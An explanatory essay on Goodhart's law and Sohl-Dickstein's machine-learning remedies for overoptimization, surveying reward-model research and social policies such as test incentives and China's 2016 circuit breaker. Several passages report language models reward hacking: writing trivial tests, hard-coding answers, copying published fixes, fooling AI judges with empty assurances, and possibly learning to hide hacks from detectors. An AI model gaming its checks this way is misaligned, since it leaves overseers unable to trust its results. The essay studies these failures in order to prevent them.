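# Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's machine-learning remedies for overoptimization in society and AI

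## The essay's argument and when it holds

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the wording most people now use. In a November 2022 blog post, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued for a stronger version, in which pursuing a stand-in measure effectively enough makes what it stands for worse. Machine-learning researchers call one case of this overfitting, and he suggested that their standard fixes for it might also help institutions.

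Sohl-Dickstein invented diffusion models, the technique behind many AI image generators. He led a research team at Google Brain, according to an ICLR conference biography from around the time of the essay. He has since moved to Anthropic, which is his listed affiliation in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-wrote. In September 2023 he repeated the essay's argument in a post on AI risks and asked for remedies for overfitting that would work in social systems. The 2026 paper concludes that badly specified training goals deserve relatively more worry, but it does not address his remedies.

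Sohl-Dickstein offers the essay tentatively. He calls his social examples "possibly facile" and says his ideas for randomizing elections are not necessarily good ones. He also says that if the analogy is useful, it will be because some techniques that work in machine learning also work elsewhere. A writer at the newsletter company Every took up the argument in *the optimal level of optimization*. Within three days of the essay's publication, other readers had pointed Sohl-Dickstein to similar observations in the social sciences and to a recent paper that called the same effect "overoptimization", which he thought was a good name.

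### From image classifiers to schools

The essay's main example is a program that labels images as cats, dogs, frogs or trucks. The goal, meaning what the researcher actually wants, is accuracy on images the program has never seen. The researcher cannot optimize this directly. Training on the test images would be cheating, so the researcher uses a separate set of images, the training data. The usual training method also works by tiny adjustments, most of which change no labels, so the researcher replaces accuracy with a smoother score that rises as the program gives the right label a higher probability. That score, computed on the training data, is the proxy, the measurable stand-in for the goal that the researcher optimizes.

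At first the proxy and the goal both improve. Later the model starts learning accidents of the training data (perhaps most of the frogs happen to sit on the same kind of leaf), and the proxy keeps rising while the goal stalls. A model is overfitting when it does better on its training data than on new data because it has learned such accidents. Researchers detect overfitting by testing the model on held-out data, which are examples they keep out of training. The score on those examples is called a held-out measure, and researchers monitor it but never optimize it.

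School testing is the essay's main social example. The goal is to educate children well, and the proxy is their scores on standardized tests, which American law made compulsory. Schools that focus on raising scores teach children to answer the kinds of questions on the test, at the expense of the skills the test is meant to measure.

Developers of AI systems face the same problem. They cannot ask people to judge every answer during training, so they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer and use its score as the proxy. The model that learns to act or answer is called the policy. In experiments, a more trusted judge supplies a gold score, which represents the goal and is not used in training. KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the model it started from. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and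 it grows as the policy favors answers the original would rarely have given. Reward overoptimization is training past the point where the gold score peaks. Reward hacking is a narrower term for cases where the policy earns reward through a flaw in the proxy without doing what its developers intended.

The essay lists six remedies: better proxies, penalties on extreme or complex behavior (regularization), injected noise, early stopping, less capacity and, conversely, more capacity. Capacity is the complexity of the patterns or strategies that a model or organization can carry out.

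### Three claims in one law

Sohl-Dickstein does not distinguish between three claims about what happens to the goal: that it stops improving, that it falls from its peak, and that it ends up "much worse than if you had done nothing at all". Suppose children's reading ability is 50 on some scale when a district begins to reward test scores, then rises to 60 and slips to 55. The district has lost half of its gain and should have stopped sooner, but the children still read better than before. The last claim could be true only if their reading ability fell below 50.

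According to Sohl-Dickstein, no existing term names this absolute decline. Overfitting refers to the gap when the proxy looks better than the goal, even if the goal is still improving. "Goodhart's curse", an older term, comes closer, but its definition includes a mechanism he considers wrong, the optimizer's curse. Whoever picks the best-looking of many imperfectly measured options tends to pick one whose measurement was too high. This explains why the gap widens, but not why the goal would get worse in absolute terms. His objection is sound, though it applies equally to a fall from the peak and a fall below the starting point, which the essay never distinguishes.

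An example in the forum thread *Constructing Goodhart* shows that whether optimizing a proxy leaves you worse off depends on where you start. A factory divides limited effort between quantity x and quality y, so that x² + y² = 2, and its owner wants the largest possible sum x + y. The best point is x = y = 1, for a sum of 2. If the owner measures only x, the factory ends at x = √2 and y = 0, for a sum of about 1.41. This is a loss for a factory that started at the best point. But if the factory started with perfect quality and no output, its sum was also 1.41, so it rises to 2 and then falls back to its starting value.

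### When the goal turns down

Sohl-Dickstein writes that in machine learning "it mostly doesn't matter what our goal and proxy are", though he concedes in a footnote that this glosses over a lot of variation. Some experiments support him. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that performance on the goal rises and then falls in a wide range of simulated environments. But the claim isn't true in general, because it fails in the simplest case one can write down.

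If the proxy equals the goal plus an independent error, and both the goal and the error are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, then half of the variation in proxy scores comes from the goal. The best estimate of the goal is therefore half the proxy score. An option with a proxy score of 4 has an expected goal value of 2, and one with a score of 40 has an expected goal value of 20. The proxy overstates the expected goal value by a factor of two, but that value keeps rising with the score. With a noisier proxy, it still rises, but more slowly. If the error has variance 9, a score of 3 predicts a goal value of 0.3 and a score of 4 predicts 0.4.

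*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this result to errors that are correlated with the goal. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, then the average goal among options that score above a high threshold m approaches m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The paper states the result for a greater than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive. But a + c is the covariance between goal and proxy, so when goal and error are jointly normal, optimizing the proxy harder lowers the average goal only if the two were negatively correlated from the start.

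When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, selecting too hard on it can erase the gains from selection. An error has a light tail if very large values are vanishingly rare, as in the normal distribution, where exceeding eight standard deviations is about fifty billion times less likely than exceeding four. It has a heavy tail if very large values remain a realistic possibility. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works through a case in which doubling the size of a large error makes it less than six times rarer. A very high score then most likely reflects one enormous error. In this case, the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. As selection on the proxy tightens, the average value of the goal first rises, then drops sharply, and finally returns to 0.5, the average with no selection.

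Majka and El-Mhamdi sort such outcomes by what happens to the goal as optimization of the proxy goes to its limit.

| Outcome | What happens to the goal | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, independent light-tailed error |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, although its correlation with the proxy fades to zero | Normal goal and normal error |
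| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error that is largest where the goal is low |

The benign case is worth pausing on. Among the top scorers the proxy says less and less about which option is better, so it has indeed ceased to be a good measure, and yet further optimization still pays. Goodhart's law in Strathern's wording can therefore be true while even the mildest of the three claims is false. The weak category, for its part, covers both a goal that levels off and one that rises and then falls back. (The word "strong" needs care. El-Mhamdi and Hoang apply it to any negative correlation between goal and proxy among the top scorers, which is a fall from the peak, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) follows them.)

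Heavy tails alone do not establish Sohl-Dickstein's most alarming claim. If the error is independent of the goal, an option with a higher goal value needs less luck to clear any given threshold, so the options that clear it are on average at least as good as options chosen at random. An institution could still end up worse off than before if its starting point was better than a random choice. But the average can fall below the random level only if the error depends on the goal.

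Majka and El-Mhamdi build such a case, in which the worst options tend to have the largest errors. The goal averages 1 and cannot go below 0. For one choice of their parameters, keeping only the options that score above 100 leaves an average goal of about 0.0001. Oddly, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster here, so the link between error and goal matters as much as the tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the goal can become infinitely bad even if the error has an average of zero and the same small variance at every value of the goal. This happens if enormous errors are most common where the goal is worst. Checking the proxy's average accuracy would not reveal the danger.

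Even a high correlation between proxy and goal offers little protection when errors are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for this case. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. It is not known how often real proxies have such errors, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies. The strong version of Goodhart's law is best read as a warning that applies under certain conditions, which decision-makers can seldom check in advance.

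### Three gaps between proxy and goal

The tails of the error distribution describe how large the errors are, but the choice of remedy depends more on where they come from. A single school test can have three sources of error. Its forty questions are a small sample of the syllabus. It may measure the wrong thing, such as skill at multiple choice. And teachers whose pay depends on it may drill the children or alter their answers.

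Only the small-sample case is overfitting in the strict sense. There, the training score and the goal use the same measure on different examples. Training on more examples reduces the error, and testing on new ones from the same source reveals it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide the law into four mechanisms. The one that fits here is the regressional mechanism, in which selecting for a high score also selects for luck. They consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. As the normal case shows, luck alone does not necessarily make the goal fall. Sohl-Dickstein attributes the fall to a model having just enough capacity to fit its training data, which it can do only by behaving wildly on other inputs.

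A proxy that measures the wrong thing corresponds to two of Manheim and Garrabrant's other mechanisms. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes a system out of the range in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. They give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that weak optimization may give no sign of the problem, so a proxy can work in every mild test and then fail when optimized harder. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher changes the grades.

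El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a wrong measure of this kind. An algorithm recommended content to a user whose tastes drifted toward whatever the user had already seen, and the measure underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best candidate scored 56,539 on the goal, while the candidate that ranked first on the measure scored 986. Adding more simulated users with the same mistaken assumption would not have helped, just as doubling the length of a bad test would only measure the wrong thing more precisely.

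Manheim and Garrabrant call it adversarial Goodhart when people change their behavior to game a measure. Their example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. They also cite Campbell's law, which holds that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. In such cases, the proxy may have been good until people learned what depended on it. A held-out measure helps only while nobody has a reason to game it too.

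Manheim and Garrabrant say that the mechanisms in these categories often occur together, but the analogy with overfitting is exact only when the error comes from a small sample. Training images do not react to the researcher, who can measure the real goal by testing on new images from the same source. Most of the essay's social examples involve other mechanisms. Cash bonuses for scientific papers produce paper mills because people respond to the money, and easy access to nutrient-rich food produces obesity because access to food is not the same as health. Reward models have a sampling problem because they learn from a limited number of human judgments, but the people judging may also prefer an answer that is merely persuasive. Collecting more judgments reduces the sampling error but does not correct for that preference.

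## Improving the measure and stopping in time

Two of the essay's remedies need information about the goal that does not come from the proxy. Early stopping uses this information to decide when to quit, and better proxies use it to correct the measure. Sohl-Dickstein calls early stopping the "single most effective tool" that machine learning has against catastrophic overfitting. It works in three steps:

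1. Before training, set aside some held-out examples.
2. At regular intervals during training, score the model on those examples and save a copy of it.
3. When the held-out score starts to get worse, stop, even if the training score is still improving, and go back to the saved copy that scored best.

Held-out scores fluctuate between checks, so researchers usually wait for several bad scores in a row before stopping training. They also keep a third set of examples for the final test, because they pick the copy of the model with the best held-out score, and that score tends to slightly overstate how well the model performs.

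A school district could do most of this. Suppose it pays schools for results on one test and each year gives a random sample of children a second test, with no rewards or penalties attached. If scores on the first test keep rising while scores on the second start to fall, the district should stop raising the bonuses. A machine-learning researcher who notices such a decline late can return to a saved copy of the model, losing only some computing time. The district can't restore its schools to the way they were two years earlier, so it may have to live with the damage.

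### Where the gold score peaks

Researchers had often seen reward overoptimization in language models, but measuring it takes many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model, whose score they treated as the gold score. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers usually counted to measure a model's size. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels, and used these as proxies.

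The researchers optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged policy produces n answers to a question, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

For best-of-n sampling, a simple formula fits the results: R = d(α − βd). R is the gain in gold score over the original policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's faults eat into that improvement. The KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25:

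| d | Samples per question (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 148 | 1 (the peak) |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Six samples deliver three-quarters of the possible gain, so stopping a little too soon sacrifices little of it. Beyond d = 4, the policy does worse than it did before any optimization, which is the most severe of the three claims in Sohl-Dickstein's law, but the researchers did not sample that heavily. They chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples and then tested it on up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

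Reinforcement learning follows a different formula, R = d(α − β log d), and needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement. A safe limit on KL divergence for one method therefore can't be used to set the limit for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Larger reward models made better proxies. As their size grew, β fell smoothly, which makes the peak higher and later. In the example above, halving β to 0.125 would move the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and double its height. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not change it.

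The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started better, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence that a more capable model need not overoptimize sooner, though it comes from only two sizes.

Developers often try to prevent overoptimization with a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward so that the policy stays close to the original. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made the policy settle sooner. But the penalty raised the proxy score at any given distance, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have thought the penalty was improving the policy. Gao and colleagues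 caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain why the gold score falls, so either the errors have another form, such as heavy tails, or something else is going wrong. The researchers mostly attribute the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length has stopped helping.

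The experiment defined the gold model's preferences as the goal, so it includes errors in the proxies but leaves out any mismatch between the gold model's preferences and what people want. When human judges replace the gold model, their judgments can also differ from what people want.

### Stopping without seeing the goal

Gao and colleagues could measure the gold score at any point. A developer who could easily do the same would have little need for a proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* therefore proposes a stopping rule that needs only a limit on how far apart the proxy and the goal can be. It expresses this limit as an angle θ, where 0° means that the two rank all policies in the same order.

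At first, training can change the policy's behavior in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest. Later, limits on what behavior is possible force it to change direction, and it gains less proxy reward per unit of change in behavior. The rule is to stop once this rate of gain falls below sin θ times the highest possible rate, where θ is the largest angle the developer assumes there could be between the proxy and the real goal. If θ is 30°, training stops when the rate falls below half its maximum. After that point, at least one goal within 30° of the proxy would be getting worse, and the developer cannot rule out that it is the real one.

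The researchers tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares. The goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the policies lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops as soon as any permitted goal would suffer, even though most would still be improving. The researchers therefore recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

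The stopping rule also depends on a good estimate of the angle θ. If the true angle is larger than the estimate, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Experts could estimate the angle by judging the policy's behavior directly, but this again requires an independent view of the goal.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict reward hacking before training starts. They trained language models to solve programming problems in two settings, each with a known loophole. In one, the model could write its own test function and pass by making the test trivial. In the other, it could hard-code the answers to the examples it had been shown. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

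A model's initial rate of hacking did not alone determine when it reached this point. The onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. The researchers built a simulator that tracks, for each problem, the chances of a correct answer, a hack or some other failure, and how success on one problem changes those chances on the others. They fitted it to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the onset for a model with 4 billion under eight training plans not used in the fitting. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when they used five real runs of each plan to predict further runs.

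A developer can use such a forecast to choose a better plan as well as a stopping time. When Deng and colleagues used the simulator to pick orderings of the same problems, hacking took over, on average, 96.6% later than with four ordinary orderings. Putting easy problems first, a common choice, made hacking set in earlier, as did allowing more attempts per problem. The forecast is limited as a stopping rule because the best moment to stop has probably passed by the time half of all answers are hacks. The simulator also learns from labeled hacks, so it can predict the spread only of loopholes that developers already know how to detect.

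### What a better proxy can achieve

Sohl-Dickstein's first remedy is to bring the proxy closer to the goal. In machine learning, this often means collecting training examples that resemble the situations in which people will use the model. Collecting more human comparisons can improve a reward model, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence.

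The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and even perfect use of the data can do no better than pick the best of those. If answer quality is normally distributed, the best of a large number of answers improves only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises √log M from about 2.5 to 3.6. Doubling √log M from its value at 600 comparisons would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

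The result also suggests stopping at a KL limit that grows with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising the limit by only about 2.3. A tighter limit wastes some of the data, and a looser one risks overoptimization. The starting value still has to be found by experiment, because it depends on how much a comparison on one question reveals about answers to another.

In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold score, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest proxies, plain log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the general pattern of rapidly shrinking returns. The researchers selected among answers from a fixed policy rather than training one, and they have not yet tested the law with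 human judges. Their labels came from the gold model, so the experiments leave out human judges' mistaken preferences, which more data would not correct.

Adding different judges seems a natural response to that problem. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested it on grade-school mathematics in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They rewarded a language model according to how likely a judge model was to answer yes to "Is the answer correct?" At first the model judged its own work, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the judge gave high scores to solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be right.

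The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four judges: the model itself and three others from different developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found phrases that persuaded most of the judges. Averaging cancels errors that differ between judges, but not errors they share. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy trained on an AI judge's scores can learn to exploit that judge's blind spots, and that policies and judges that adapt to each other often converge on the same blind spots.

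Giving the judge correct answers helped far more than adding judges. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the true answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with only 1% it slipped slightly. They note that early stopping would also have avoided the collapse but left the judge just as easy to fool. Anyone with few trusted answers faces a trade-off, because answers used in the reward can no longer serve as a held-out measure.

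Another way to improve a proxy is to search for its loopholes and close them. The electronics company Xiaomi did this on a large scale when it trained the models described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Many of the training tasks asked a model to fix a bug in an old version of a public program, and software tests decided the reward. Some models found the published fix instead, for example by installing a newer version of the program and copying the code.

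Xiaomi's team deleted leftover files and later versions that could reveal the solution, and cut off network access to published fixes. They then had a separate AI agent look for remaining ways to cheat. It found many the team had never seen, and the team kept fixing and searching until the agent could no longer cheat in any environment. They also checked whether the tests matched the written tasks. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent independently judged the results. A wrong solution that passed suggested a gap in the tests, and a correct one that failed suggested the tests were too strict.

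The team kept auditing during training and gave no reward to solutions that the grader confirmed as hacks. These made up less than 2% of the total throughout. That figure leaves out any hacks the grader missed, and Deng and colleagues warn that using a hack detector in the reward may teach a model to hide its hacks. Still, the approach corrects what the proxy measures, which more comparisons of the same kind cannot do.

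### Deadlines, blackouts and break-ups

Outside machine learning, improving a proxy means changing laws, incentives and social norms so that they encourage what people actually want. Sohl-Dickstein describes this as the standard approach to social systems and offers no new way of doing it. A legislature could adapt Xiaomi's procedure by paying tax lawyers to find loopholes in a draft tax law, amending the draft, and repeating this until the lawyers find no more. Continuing the audits after the law passes would be harder, because the lawyers best at finding loopholes would then be working for taxpayers.

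His five examples of early stopping are more specific. Each should have a held-out measure and someone who watches it, but most have neither.

| Proposal | What triggers the stop | Held-out measure | Who watches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short deadlines for proposals | A date | None | Nobody |
| Trading halts | Volatility above a threshold | Volatility | The exchange, but also every trader |
| Antitrust break-ups | A company is preventing competition | The state of competition | Regulators and courts |
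| A cap on deliberation | The time spent is worth almost as much as the decision | None | Nobody |
| Press blackouts before elections | A date, such as 48 hours before the vote | None | Nobody |

The three proposals without a held-out measure are fixed limits, like deciding in advance to train a model for 1,000 steps. A fixed limit can still be useful. A short deadline for grant applications, for example, keeps applicants from putting effort into writing instead of the work itself. But a limit helps only if whoever sets it knows roughly when further optimization starts to harm the goal, and nothing in the scheme would reveal a mistake. A funder could check the deadline by varying it between calls for applications and comparing how the funded projects turn out.

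The cap on deliberation has the same weakness, because it accounts only for the cost of the analysis. If a decision is worth $500 and your time is worth $50 an hour, you would decide after about ten hours, whether your analysis stopped helping after two hours or is still improving the choice at ten.

Companies seek profit, while antitrust regulators use a separate measure, whether rivals can compete. That measure can still be manipulated, because a company facing a break-up has good reason to influence how regulators define its market. After a break-up, the successor companies keep optimizing for profit with fewer resources each, so a break-up is closer to a limit on capacity than to a halt in optimization.

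Trading halts look most like early stopping in machine learning, since an exchange monitors a number and suspends trading when that number crosses a threshold. Unlike in early stopping, traders can also see the number and the threshold.

### China's circuit breaker

China introduced such a rule at the start of 2016. It had announced the plan the previous September, after a summer in which Shanghai's main index fell by more than 40%, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* (2016). The exchanges would halt trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose or fell by more than 5% during a day, according to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. They would close for the rest of the day if the change exceeded 7%.

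On January 4, the index fell by 5% and the first halt began. Investors knew that if it fell another two percentage points, they would be unable to sell until the next day. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reports that they rushed to sell before then. When trading resumed, the index reached the 7% limit in seven minutes, on the highest trading volume of the day. On January 7, the breaker closed the market again half an hour into the morning session, and the regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

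BOFIT reports that the regulator said the breaker had amplified volatility. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that the regulator's spokesman said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but that its negative effect had outweighed the positive one. Prices had fallen 5% before the first halt, so the breaker cannot explain the whole decline. The strongest evidence against the breaker is the rush to sell in the minutes between the two limits.

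In machine learning, the training process does not react to the stopping rule, but Chinese investors reacted to theirs because it threatened to trap their money at a publicly known level. Analysts and investors told Fortune that the two limits were too low and too close together. Wider spacing would have given investors less reason to rush after the first halt, but any public threshold that locks people in gives them some reason to leave early.

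## Adding penalties and randomness

Unlike early stopping and better proxies, penalties and noise can work without an independent way to assess the goal. They also do not require anyone to predict how a model or an organization will exploit the proxy. According to Sohl-Dickstein, almost any penalty on departures from typical behavior works well in machine learning. But penalties differ in what they treat as typical, and each fails to prevent some kinds of exploitation.

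### What a penalty treats as typical

The standard penalty applies to a model's parameters, and small parameters count as typical. Training minimizes the error on the training data plus λ times the sum of the squared parameters, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model predicts exam points from two nearly identical inputs, the study hours that a student and a parent each report. Weights of 10 and −9 give the same prediction as two weights of 0.5 whenever the reports agree. If the student reports one hour more than the parent, the extreme weights add 10 points to the prediction and the equal weights add half a point. The squares sum to 181 for the extreme weights and 0.5 for the equal ones, so the penalty strongly favors the equal weights, whose predictions change less when the reports differ.

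In language-model training, the KL penalty defines typical answers as those the original model was likely to give. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) gives the known solution for maximizing the reward minus β times the KL divergence. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. An answer that the original model gives once in a million times therefore needs a reward about 13β higher to become as likely as one it gives half the time. The penalty blocks rare answers unless their proxy reward is very high. It also protects the original model's bad habits, because they are typical too.

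### Rare answers with enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors remain a realistic possibility. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a policy can then reach any average proxy score, however high, while keeping its KL divergence from the original policy arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by very occasionally giving answers that the proxy vastly overrates.

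Suppose the original policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. A new policy that scores above 1,000 in one answer out of 100 raises the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead scores above a million in one answer out of 100,000, the average again rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. If the original policy's scores were normally distributed with variance 1, scoring above 1,000 in one answer out of 100 would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

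If the goal itself has a light tail, such a policy achieves no more of it than the original policy did. Despite the paper's title, this means that all the gains from training are lost, but the result is no worse than the starting point. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores mostly looked normal, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that one of the models would badly overrate. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 while adding a KL divergence of 13.35. Because they could search only a tiny part of the possible text, these results suggest but don't prove that the two models lack heavy tails.

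The paper proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded goal, relaxing the KL penalty should keep improving performance on the goal. But Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, and in their experiments the penalty only acted like early stopping. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the goal, so that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad ones. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human preferences works as well as it does.

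Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward. The cap is harmless if extreme rewards are always mistakes. But capped rewards would penalize a stock-trading program no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Other ways to measure distance

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes two changes to the penalty. One replaces KL divergence with χ² divergence, which penalizes rare behavior much more. When an answer becomes 1,000 times more likely, KL divergence multiplies its new probability by about 7, and χ² divergence multiplies it by about 1,000. In the heavy-tailed example above, the χ² divergence is about 100,000 for the policy that scores above 1,000 and about 100 million for the one that scores above a million, so a limit on χ² divergence would exclude both.

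The other change is to compare the situations a policy gets into, not just its choices in each situation. The researchers tested this on a simulator of diabetes patients, with a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks typical if one compares only its doses, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

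The table shows the median result on the goal, where higher is better. For a chatbot that answers a single question, comparing situations is the same as comparing choices, so the researchers ran only one version of each penalty.

| Training | Glucose control (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on choices | −73.4 | 16.81 |
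| χ² penalty on choices | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on situations and choices | −48.9 | – |
| χ² penalty on situations and choices | −47.6 | – |
| Trained on the goal itself | −43.4 | – |

In glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from comparing situations, and switching from KL to χ² added little. In the language model, χ² beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the variation between KL runs. The case for changing the penalty is therefore stronger for AI agents that act over many steps than for chatbots.

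Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that if the proxy's gain exceeds a χ² penalty of the right strength, the goal must have improved too. The right strength depends on how well the proxy and goal correlate in the original policy's behavior. A correlation of 0.5 calls for about twice the penalty that 0.9 does. Using a penalty doesn't require anyone to identify the bad behavior, but setting its strength well requires measuring the goal, at least on ordinary behavior. The results in the table required more information about the goal, because the researchers report each penalty at whichever strength did best on it.

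A later proposal measures distance inside the reward model. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to discard information that does not help predict preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers were outliers in the reward model's internal representation. Penalizing outliers still lets the policy choose unusual words, as long as the reward model represents the answer as normal. Developers can also track the share of outliers to decide when to stop training early. Both the penalty and the tracking would presumably miss a hack that the reward model represents like any other answer.

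### Emails, taxes and lawsuits

Outside machine learning, Sohl-Dickstein counts anything that adds friction, cost or a penalty on complexity as regularization. He suggests a small charge for every email, a progressive tax, a tax on each bit of information that companies store about users, and a court fee proportional to the square of the number of lawsuits an organization files.

The email charge and the data tax are the same for every unit. At a tenth of a cent per email, someone who sends 40 a day pays about $15 a year, and a spammer who sends 10 million pays $10,000. The court fee rises faster than the number of suits. If it is $10 times the square of that number, 10 suits cost $1,000 and 1,000 suits cost $10 million.

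Because the fee rises so steeply, an organization can avoid most of it by splitting its suits among shell companies. If it has 1,000 suits and sets up 100 companies that file 10 each, together they pay $100,000, or 1% of the original fee. Splitting doesn't reduce the email charge, because 10 million emails cost $10,000 whether they come from one account or a thousand.

In machine learning, the squared penalty also favors splitting. One weight of 10 has a penalty of 100, while ten weights of 1 on ten copies of the same input have a total penalty of only 10. Splitting is useful in a model because it reduces reliance on any single input, but in a court it changes only the names under which suits are filed. The court could count suits by ultimate owner, but it would then have to investigate who owns each company, and the fee would lose the advantage of working without the court knowing how people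 get around it.

The fee also penalizes legitimate heavy users of the courts. The thousandth suit adds $19,990 to the bill, however strong the case. A public agency that collects unpaid child support may have thousands of sound claims, while a company that files one abusive suit pays $10. Shrinking an unusually large parameter in a model wrongs nobody, but the fee can be unfair to an organization that has good reasons to file so many suits.

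### When people adjust their data

Charles Goodhart helped work out when a squared penalty does limit gaming. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a statistician who derives a scoring formula, such as a lender's credit score, from honest data and publishes it. People then alter their own data to raise their scores, at a cost that grows with the square of the change.

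Suppose changing an input by a takes effort equivalent to a²/2 points of score. People gain by altering each input until the change equals its weight in the formula, which raises the score by the square of the weight. With weights of 3 and 1, everyone's score rises by 9 + 1 = 10, for effort equivalent to 5 points each. The total inflation is the sum of the squared weights, which is exactly what the penalty reduces. The statistician doesn't need to know which inputs people will alter. Averaging different formulas helps for the same reason. If this formula is averaged with one whose weights are 1 and 3, the new weights are 2 and 2, and the inflation falls to 8.

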